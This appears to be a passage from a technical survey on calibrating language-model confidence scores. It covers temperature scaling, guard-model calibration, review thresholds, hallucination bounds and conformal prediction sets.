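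For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned two multilingual encoders, tabularisai and XLM-EMO, on each data set separately. They tested each fine-tuned encoder on its own data set and on the others. XLM-EMO's original training data included two of the ten data sets, so its averages cover the other eight.

The best systems of each kind had similar accuracy. The average macro-F1 was 0.708 for Jev, 0.707 for OpenAI Decisions, 0.706 for GPT-6 Luna with ordinary text output, and 0.717 for tabularisai on its own data sets. Strands Decider scored lower, at 0.669. The accuracy advantage that made the PET/CT result hard to interpret is mostly absent here.

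The study measured ECE with 15 equal-width bins. The two Qwen models in the last rows are general LLMs with summed label scores.

| System | ECE, as returned | ECE, after scaling | Brier, as returned | Brier, after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.098 | 0.047 | 0.286 | 0.270 |
| OpenAI Decisions | 0.090 | 0.041 | 0.280 | 0.265 |
| Strands Decider 2B | 0.088 | 0.037 | 0.301 | 0.292 |
| tabularisai, own data set | 0.129 | 0.047 | 0.305 | 0.272 |
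| XLM-EMO, own data set | 0.134 | 0.052 | 0.308 | 0.267 |
| tabularisai, other data sets | 0.226 | 0.059 | 0.527 | 0.440 |
| XLM-EMO, other data sets | 0.195 | 0.059 | 0.443 | 0.372 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.104 | 0.058 | 0.403 | 0.379 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.074 | 0.046 | 0.309 | 0.301 |

Before scaling, all three decision models had a lower ECE than the encoders, even when the encoders had trained on the same data set. After temperatures were fitted for both the decision models and the encoders, no difference in ECE was distinguishable from zero on the encoders' own data sets. However, Strands Decider had a significantly worse Brier score than either encoder after scaling, because its confidence scores separated the emotions less well.

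The encoders needed an average temperature of 2.8, compared with about 1.4 for Jev and OpenAI Decisions and 0.8 for Strands Decider, which was slightly underconfident. In Desai and Durrett's experiments, BERT and RoBERTa needed only 1.0 to 1.4 on familiar data. Longer training is a likely reason for the difference. Desai and Durrett made at most three passes through the data, whereas Piccolo and colleagues allowed up to 20 and kept the version with the best validation macro-F1. Macro-F1 ignores confidence, so choosing a version this way doesn't prevent scores from becoming too extreme. The small size of some training sets, only about 1,300 texts, may also have contributed.

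The researchers also tested whether the class weights in their training loss caused the miscalibration. These gave extra weight to rare emotions, up to a factor of 147 for fear in one German data set. Dividing each probability by its class weight and rescaling reverses the expected distortion, but it left the calibration error unchanged. This doesn't rule out the weights as a cause, since a model trained without them might have learned something different.

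### How far the recalibration helps

Piccolo and colleagues had not stored the predictions on their validation data, so they fitted the temperatures on the test sets. They split each test set in half, fitted T on one half and measured the error on the other, then swapped the halves. This keeps the fitting and testing texts separate, but the smallest test set has 163 texts, so each half has about 80. With 15 bins, chance adds noticeably to the ECE of such small samples, so part of the remaining 0.04 to 0.05 is probably noise.

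Jev and OpenAI Decisions also round their probabilities to two decimals. If one emotion has 1.00 and the other three have 0.00, the user can't tell whether an option's true value was 0.004 or 0.0000001. The researchers replaced each zero with 0.005 before scaling. With T = 1.4, the top option then gets

$$\frac{1}{1 + 3 \times 0.005^{1/1.4}} = 0.94$$

This is the highest confidence any text can receive after scaling at that temperature. When the zeros were replaced with values from 0.001 to 0.01, Jev's average ECE stayed between 0.038 and 0.051, so rounding doesn't reverse the result of the comparison. Rounding would matter more to an operator who accepts only answers with confidence above 0.99.

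Encoders had much larger errors on data sets from other sources. Temperature scaling reduced their ECE to 0.059, but this required labelled texts from the new source. A temperature fitted on the encoder's own data set lowered the ECE only to 0.120 for tabularisai and 0.101 for XLM-EMO. The decision models had an ECE of 0.088 to 0.098 without any fitting. In this study, a decision model is therefore the better choice for both accuracy and calibration when the only labelled texts available come from another source.

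The training data of the decision models are unknown, however, and may include some of these public data sets. The averages also hide large differences in accuracy. Jev's macro-F1 was 18 points lower than tabularisai's on GoEmotions, a large collection of Reddit posts, and 13 points higher on a German set. Jev labelled 306 of the 2,034 GoEmotions texts marked "joy" as anger. The annotators' categories may not match the everyday meanings of their names, and an encoder can learn such conventions from examples. Temperature scaling can lower Jev's confidence on these texts but can't correct its labels.

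### Output format or training

Decision models differ from ordinary LLMs in their output format and often in their training. Label scoring gives an ordinary LLM the same output format without further training, which makes it possible to separate the effects of format from those of training.

Piccolo and colleagues applied label scoring to Qwen3.5-2B, which has the same size and base model as Strands Decider. Label scoring and generated answers differed by only 0.001 in macro-F1. Strands Decider was still 9.6 points better than the label-scored model. Its ECE was also lower, at 0.088 against 0.104 before scaling and 0.037 against 0.058 after. These advantages must come from its training, part of which taught it to reproduce the outputs of the larger Qwen3.5-4B.

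Training also made the answers more stable. Qwen3.5-2B's macro-F1 had a standard deviation of 7.3 points across the four prompts, and the model chose the first option in about 36% of cases instead of the expected 25%. Label scoring changed neither problem. For Strands Decider, the standard deviation was 1.2 points and the preference for the first option was 1.4 percentage points.

The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because Strands Decider was trained from the base model, while Qwen3.5-2B has been instruction-tuned, which can itself distort the probabilities. Testing the base model with label scoring would show whether the decision training improved calibration or only avoided this distortion.

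The results for the larger Qwen3.5-4B are another reason not to credit the format. With plain label scoring, the model had the lowest ECE of any system before scaling, 0.074. Its lead over Strands Decider was small but statistically clear, and it disappeared after scaling. An operator with access to an open model's logits may therefore get equally good confidence scores without a decision model, though more slowly. On the same type of processor, the label-scored Qwen3.5-4B took 178 milliseconds per text and Strands Decider took 62.

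The researchers could run only part of the corresponding test on OpenAI's service, because GPT-6 Luna's ordinary interface returns a probability only for the answer it chooses, which rules out label scoring. That probability might still allow a rough check of top-label calibration, but the study doesn't include one. OpenAI Decisions and GPT-6 Luna were equally accurate, and OpenAI Decisions was 5.4 times faster when the researchers sent one request at a time. For closed models like GPT-6 Luna, the practical benefit of the decision format is that it also gives users probabilities for the other answers.

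### The missing test

None of these studies isolates the effect of the encoder design. The models differ in size, pretraining data and later training, and Jev's internals are not publicly known. The Ettin suite, released in 2025, would allow a much cleaner test because it contains pairs of encoders and decoders (GPT-style generative models) trained on the same data. There seems to be no published measurement of their calibration.

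A good experiment would add the same kind of classification layer to both models in a pair and fine-tune them on the same labelled texts, with the same loss and stopping rule. Both would then give one probability per label, so differences in the scoring rule would not affect the comparison. Researchers would fit a temperature for each model on a separate calibration set and compare ECE and NLL before and after scaling, on familiar and shifted data. They would need several training runs per model, because differences between runs could be as large as the difference between the models.

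If the pairs differed only before scaling, the choice of architecture would hardly matter to anyone with a calibration set. A difference in NLL that remained after scaling would mean that one design separates right answers from wrong ones better, or makes errors that a single temperature can't correct. Adding label scoring for the decoder would show how much of its calibration error comes from the usual way of reading a generative model's confidence.

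## What a calibrated score does and does not tell its user

A calibrated score gives the share of outputs with that score that are correct, over many cases like those in the calibration set. That is enough to decide which outputs to accept automatically and which to send to a person. The score doesn't show whether it holds for a particular group of cases, why the model is unsure, or what will happen when the data change.

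### Setting a threshold

Suppose an undetected error costs ten times as much as a human review, and review always catches the error. If a review costs 1, accepting an output with confidence c has an expected cost of 10(1 − c). Review is cheaper when

$$10(1-c) > 1, \quad \text{that is, when } c < 0.9$$

If reviewers catch only a share r of the errors, the threshold becomes 1 − 1/(10r). It falls from 0.9 at r = 1 to 0.875 at r = 0.8, so less reliable reviewers should get fewer cases.

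In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 outputs, 700 have a confidence of 0.97, 200 have 0.85 and 100 have 0.60. Each review costs 1 and each uncaught error costs 10. If the scores are calibrated, accepting every output lets through 21 + 30 + 40 = 91 errors and costs 910, while reviewing every output costs 1,000. Reviewing only the 300 outputs scored 0.85 or 0.60 costs 300, and the 21 errors left among the others cost 210, for a total of 510. This saving depends on calibration. If the outputs scored 0.97 are right only 88% of the time, 84 errors get through and the total rises to 1,140, more than the cost of reviewing everything.

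An operator with labelled data could instead try many thresholds on the raw scores and keep the one with the lowest total cost. Unlike calibrated scores, which work with any ratio of costs, that threshold would suit only one.

*MICE for CATs* (Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) applies the same rule to language models that call external tools, for example to delete a file. In its high-risk setting, a correct call earns 1 point, a wrong call loses 9, and doing nothing earns 0, so the system should make a call only if its confidence is above 0.9. With raw token probabilities as the confidence, Llama 3.2 3B lost an average of 1.53 points per request. Histogram binning lowered its smooth ECE from 0.312 to 0.036 and raised its average score to 0.000. Calibration therefore eliminated the average loss, but at this level of risk the system was no more useful than one that never calls a tool.

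### Guard models for content moderation

Companies that run chatbots use guard models to classify users' prompts and the chatbot's responses as safe or unsafe. A company could follow the guard's label when its confidence is high and send the rest to human moderators. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested whether the confidence scores are good enough for this. They ran nine open guard models on 12 data sets and computed the confidence from the logits of the two label words.

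Even the best-calibrated models had large calibration errors. WildGuard had the lowest average ECE on prompts, 0.144, and MD-Judge had the lowest on responses, 0.114. On one set of prompts, most of the confidence scores from Llama-Guard, Llama-Guard3 and WildGuard were above 0.9, so if moderators reviewed only predictions scored below 0.9, they would see few of these models' mistakes. WildGuard's ECE on prompts ranged from 0.044 to 0.338 across data sets. Llama-Guard's ECE on a set of harmful requests was 0.681, which is possible only if it confidently labelled many of them safe.

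The study also used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% and an ECE of 0.349 on these prompts, and Liu and colleagues treat this ECE as a sign of unreliable predictions. But if F1 is for the harmful class, as is usual, at most 13% of the labels were wrong, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.13 of the ECE. WildGuard must therefore have been underconfident on many of these prompts, unless the two figures were computed from different labels. Underconfidence would send too many cases to moderators, which costs money but is safer than sending too few.

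Recalibration helped only a little, probably because the researchers fitted each temperature on one small data set and used it on all the others. On that data set, temperature scaling lowered Llama-Guard's ECE from 0.205 to 0.094, but its average over all seven sets of prompts fell only from 0.285 to 0.263. Scaling raised MD-Judge's average on responses from 0.114 to 0.145. Contextual calibration, which needs no labels, lowered the average ECE on prompts by at most 0.029 for five of the six models that can classify them. It raised the average for the sixth, WildGuard, to 0.241, and nearly tripled MD-Judge's average on responses, to 0.333. A company that wants to use such scores with a threshold will probably have to label a sample of its own traffic.

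### Groups that an average hides

Suppose a classifier assigns a confidence of 0.9 to each of 1,000 messages. It is right on 92% of the 900 English messages and 72% of the 100 French ones. That makes 828 + 72 = 900 correct answers, so the score is perfectly calibrated overall, but someone who uses the classifier only for French messages will see a 28% error rate, nearly three times the 10% that the score implies.

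Real differences between groups can be larger. When Liu and colleagues grouped chatbot responses to jailbreaks by the model that produced them, Llama-Guard's ECE was 0.105 on responses from Llama 2 and 0.494 on responses from Solar. They suspect that guards trained on a single model's responses generalise poorly.

*Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-8B had an ECE of only 0.047 across seven kinds of French-language task combined. On one of them, judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the ECE was between 0.25 and 0.29, and the model was right only 59% of the time. The test set has 21 groups of 160 questions, and the average ECE within a group was 0.12. Some of that 0.12 is noise from the small groups, but much of the rest must be errors in opposite directions that cancel when all the answers are binned together.

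The remedy is to measure calibration separately for each group that matters and to fit a separate temperature for each group with enough labels. Yu and colleagues found that a single temperature lowered the NLL overall but raised it on some data sets, and that separate temperatures reversed most of these increases. This approach can correct miscalibration only in groups that someone has thought to check.

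### Different kinds of doubt

A confidence of 0.5 can mean that the input is ambiguous or that the model lacks knowledge. The review "It lasted two days" may be praise or a complaint, depending on the product, so even an expert could not label it with certainty. A classifier might also give 0.5 to a clear complaint in a language it has barely learned. If the classifier is right on half of each kind, both scores are calibrated. More information about the product would help in the first case, and a better model or a reviewer who knows the language would help in the second. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic.

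A generative model's token probabilities also reflect uncertainty about wording. Kotla and Kotla (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, listed the plausible next tokens that Gemma 2B gives after "The capital of France is". The list contained "Paris", "the", "a" and "located". All four can continue the sentence truthfully, so a low probability for "Paris" would not show that the model was unsure of the capital. Grouping complete answers by meaning removes much of this uncertainty, but it doesn't show whether the rest comes from ambiguity or a lack of knowledge.

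A score also doesn't show why the model chose its answer. Liu and colleagues replaced chatbots' responses with a single space and asked guard models whether the response was safe. Llama-Guard3 gave "safe" an average probability of 0.63 when the user's prompt was safe and 0.16 when it was not. Since the response was blank in both cases, the model evidently based its answer on the prompt. A moderator could not tell this from the score, and temperature scaling would not correct it.

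### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Two calibrated systems can differ greatly in how well their scores rank right outputs above wrong ones. Suppose both are right on 80 of 100 outputs. The first gives every output a confidence of 0.80. The second gives 0.98 to 75 outputs and 0.26 to the other 25. With time to review only 25 outputs, the operator of the first system has to choose at random and finds about five of the 20 errors. The operator of the second reviews the 25 low-scoring outputs and finds 18 or 19.

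With two labels, temperature scaling cannot change how cases rank by confidence, because the case with the larger logit margin has the higher confidence at every temperature. With three or more labels, it can change the order of two cases, because flattening the distribution lowers the top label's probability less when only one other label has substantial probability. For example, a case with probabilities (0.51, 0.4898, 0.0002) ranks below one with (0.63, 0.185, 0.185) at T = 1 but above it at T = 2. Whether such a change improves the ranking depends on which kind of case the model more often labels correctly.

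Larger gains are possible when the confidence comes from sampled answers. Lamb and colleagues ran one test in which the answer to be graded stayed the same at every temperature. The model wrote it by always choosing the most probable token, and the researchers used the ten sampled answers only to measure uncertainty. For Qwen2.5 7B, these are the AUROCs, again using the entropy of the groups' shares:

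| Data set | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | Fitted T |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.755 | 0.833 | 0.849 |
| Natural Questions | 0.690 | 0.749 | 0.758 |
| SQuAD | 0.590 | 0.653 | 0.707 |

On the first two data sets, using a temperature of 0.5 instead of 1 gave most of the improvement. Fitting the temperature mattered more on SQuAD. Accuracy also generally rose faster with the fitted temperature as the system withheld its least confident answers. On SQuAD this benefit appeared after the system withheld only a few answers, while on TriviaQA it came mainly after the system withheld many.

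Ranking the same samples better usually requires more information. Subramani and colleagues get it from the model's intermediate layers. They decode a preliminary output from each layer, measure its similarity to the final output, and train a small classifier on these similarities and the raw probability. For Llama 3.2 3B, one version of the classifier had about the same smooth ECE as histogram binning (0.041 against 0.036). When a wrong call lost as many points as a correct one earned, the classifier gained an average of 0.071 points per request, while histogram binning gained nothing.

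### When the data change

A temperature that fits the calibration set can be wrong for other data, as BERT's was on HellaSWAG. Image models have the same problem. In *Soft Calibration Objectives for Neural Networks* (2021), Karandikar, Cain and colleagues chose the temperature that minimized a smoothed version of ECE instead of NLL. This lowered calibration error more than ordinary temperature scaling, especially on distorted photographs. They also found that adding a calibration term to the training loss gave better uncertainty estimates under distribution shift than ordinary training followed by temperature scaling.

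Whether recalibration is necessary depends on the kind of shift. In October 2026, Yu and colleagues published a test of a common, mild shift, the small errors people make when typing French. They took questions from seven kinds of task, including review ratings, reading comprehension and mathematics, and altered them in one of three ways: leaving out apostrophes ("jai" for "j'ai"), leaving out accents ("ecole" for "école"), or replacing letters with their neighbours on a French keyboard. Each of the 4,200 questions had a light and a heavy version. The heavy version added more changes to the light one, up to about 5% of words for apostrophes and 10% for the other two. Two language models, and people who checked a sample, confirmed that the changes had not altered the correct answers.

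Six models chose from the listed options. The researchers used 840 questions to fit temperatures and the other 3,360 for testing. Heavy changes lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points and raised every model's NLL and Brier score. This table compares temperatures fitted on the original and the heavily altered text, and gives the ECE on the heavily altered test questions:

| Model | T, original text | T, altered text | ECE, unscaled | ECE, T from original text |
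|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.15 | 1.17 | 0.056 | 0.024 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.22 | 1.22 | 0.060 | 0.026 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.046 | 0.015 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.03 | 2.10 | 0.242 | 0.056 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.89 | 1.81 | 0.168 | 0.061 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2.38 | 2.37 | 0.166 | 0.031 |

The temperature fitted on clean text worked well for every model, and refitting it would have changed very little. For Gemma 3 12B, lowering T from 1.89 to 1.81 would raise a two-way confidence only from 0.90 to 0.91.

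Restoring the text with LanguageTool, a spelling and grammar checker, raised accuracy on the heavily altered questions by 0.2 to 0.9 points but had little effect on calibration. Gemma 3 27B's NLL fell from 0.897 to 0.879 with restoration alone, to 0.605 with temperature scaling alone, and to 0.592 with both. Restoration corrects some answers and scaling corrects the probabilities, so using both gave the lowest NLL and Brier score for all six models.

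Even when the averages were stable, confidence scores could be wrong within a particular range. Among Qwen3-14B's answers with a confidence between 0.4 and 0.5, accuracy was 51% on the original text and 34% on the heavily altered text, although the mean confidence was about 0.46 both times. With a threshold of 0.9, all of these answers would go to review anyway. More generally, when an alteration turned a right answer into a wrong one, the gap between the model's top two options had usually been small on the original text. With heavy changes, between 63% and 94% of the answers that became wrong came from the quarter of originally correct answers with the smallest gap.

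These results apply to small spelling changes that left the tasks, the mix of labels and the correct answers the same. The guard models were tested on new kinds of prompts, where a temperature fitted on other data improved calibration much less. An operator can't tell from the scores alone which situation applies, so it is sensible to label a few hundred recent cases from time to time and measure calibration again.

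### Why a calibrated base model must sometimes be wrong

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, prove that a well-calibrated base model must make up some facts. The proof concerns arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the year *The Shining* was published as an example. A model can learn that year only by reading it, whereas it can work out a sum it has never seen.

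The argument runs as follows, for a model that writes statements without a prompt:

1. Some facts in new text will be missing from the training data. A classic estimate of their share, which goes back to Alan Turing, is the fraction of training facts that appear exactly once. The reason is that if someone removes one document, its fact is new to the remaining documents exactly when it appeared nowhere else. Suppose the share is 20%.
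2. Group all possible statements by the probability that the model gives each of them. The model is calibrated, in Kalai and Vempala's sense, if each group's total probability equals the group's share of real text. Facts from the training data make up only 80% of real text, so a calibrated model cannot put all its probability on them. About 20% has to go to statements that it has never seen.
3. Among the unseen statements, the model cannot tell true from false, and far more are false. Nearly all of that 20% therefore goes to falsehoods.

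With probability at least 99% over the training data, the simplest version of the bound is

$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge \text{MF} - \text{Mis} - \frac{300\,|F|}{|H|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where MF is the fraction of facts that appear once, Mis is the miscalibration, |F| and |H| are the numbers of true and false statements, and n is the number of training documents.

The proof assumes that each document contains at most one fact, that the training data contain no errors, and that false statements greatly outnumber true ones. It also assumes that, after training, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency. Kalai and Vempala relax this last assumption in other versions. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without the assumption about frequency, the bound gives no information once the training data are large enough compared with the number of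 unseen statements. Dropping the other assumptions would mostly increase the model's errors, since real training text contains mistakes that a model can repeat.

The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It doesn't explain why models invent facts that appear many times in their training data, such as references to well-known books, or why they make mistakes in arithmetic. Those errors have other causes. The result also doesn't apply to a model that is no longer calibrated. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) reports that deliberately concentrating probability on well-learned facts reduced hallucination. The effects of miscalibration and of facts that appear once varied considerably between models and data sets, so the bound is a poor predictor of actual hallucination rates.

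In the theorem, "calibrated" describes how often a model writes each statement, not the confidence score it reports. Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and picks one of 365 dates at random. It will almost always be wrong, but if it reports a confidence of 1/365, or about 0.003, that score is perfectly calibrated. The theorem therefore doesn't show that confidence scores are unreliable. A calibrated score lets a system recognise such guesses and withhold them.

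### Abstaining

A follow-up, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, adds prompts and the answer "I don't know". It turns the question into one about classification. Any model can serve as a test of whether a statement is valid, by accepting those to which it gives more than a certain probability. If the set of valid statements is V and the set of errors is E, then

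$$\text{error rate} \ge 2 \times (\text{error rate of that test}) - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where the test has to separate training-style statements from an equal number of random errors, and δ measures miscalibration at that one probability. A model that can't recognise falsehoods must therefore write some, unless δ is large.

For arbitrary facts, the new bound is much tighter than the old one. With one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, the old bound's term 300|F|/|H| is 0.82, which makes that bound useless when 20% of facts appear once. The new bound's term is 2/364, or about 0.005. With the same 20% and a billion training examples, the new bound implies an error rate of at least 0.19 for a perfectly calibrated model.

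Kalai and colleagues state that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. A program could answer questions using a database and a calculator, reply "I don't know" to everything else, and never make anything up. It would be badly calibrated as a model of text, because people rarely write that way.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes the persistence of hallucination after post-training partly to benchmarks that reward guessing. Nine of the ten benchmarks it examines give no credit for "I don't know". It proposes stating a confidence target t in each question, giving 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds 0.9. This is the same threshold rule as for human review, except that the model says "I don't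 know" instead of passing the case to a reviewer. The rule requires confidence that is calibrated around the threshold, which the scoring incentive alone does not provide.

### Sets of answers with guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers instead of one answer with a score. The user chooses an error rate, such as 10%, and the method guarantees that the set contains the correct answer at least 90% of the time. It needs a calibration set but doesn't require the model's probabilities to be calibrated.

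In the simplest version, each label's score is 1 minus its probability, so improbable labels have high scores. Suppose an operator computes the score of the correct label for each of 99 calibration reviews, and the 90th smallest score is 0.85. The set for a new review then contains every label with a score of at most 0.85, which means a probability of at least 0.15. The battery review had probabilities of 0.79 for "negative", 0.17 for "neutral" and 0.04 for "positive", so its set contains "negative" and "neutral".

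The guarantee holds because, if the new review is of the same kind as the 99 others, the score of its correct label is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. That score therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The argument works with any model and any score, but a poor model produces large sets.

The coverage guarantee of conformal prediction assumes exchangeability, meaning that the calibration examples and the new one were equally likely to come in any order. Distribution shift breaks this assumption, and can also make a fitted temperature wrong. The guarantee is also an average over all inputs, so sets that contain the correct label for 90% of messages overall might do so for 92% of English messages and 72% of French ones. It does not apply separately to each set size either, so when a set contains a single label, that label may be right less than 90% of the time.

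For generated text, the sets can be too large to use. Kotla and Kotla applied a standard version to the next token from Gemma 2B, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. The sets contained the correct token 91.2% of the time but held 847 tokens on average. Removing tokens that never had a noticeable probability and setting T = 0.1 reduced the average to 4.3 tokens and coverage to 89.7%. With the same settings on encyclopaedia text, coverage fell to 88.4%.

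One of their comparisons casts doubt on these figures. They report only 76.4% coverage with T = 0.1 and the full vocabulary. The guarantee holds at any fixed temperature as long as the calibration scores use the same temperature, so a shortfall this large suggests an error in the procedure.

A set of possible answers suits a user who can check a short list, such as a doctor with three possible diagnoses. A calibrated probability is more convenient for deciding whether to accept an answer or send it to review, because the user can apply it directly when weighing the harm of a wrong answer against the effort of a review.
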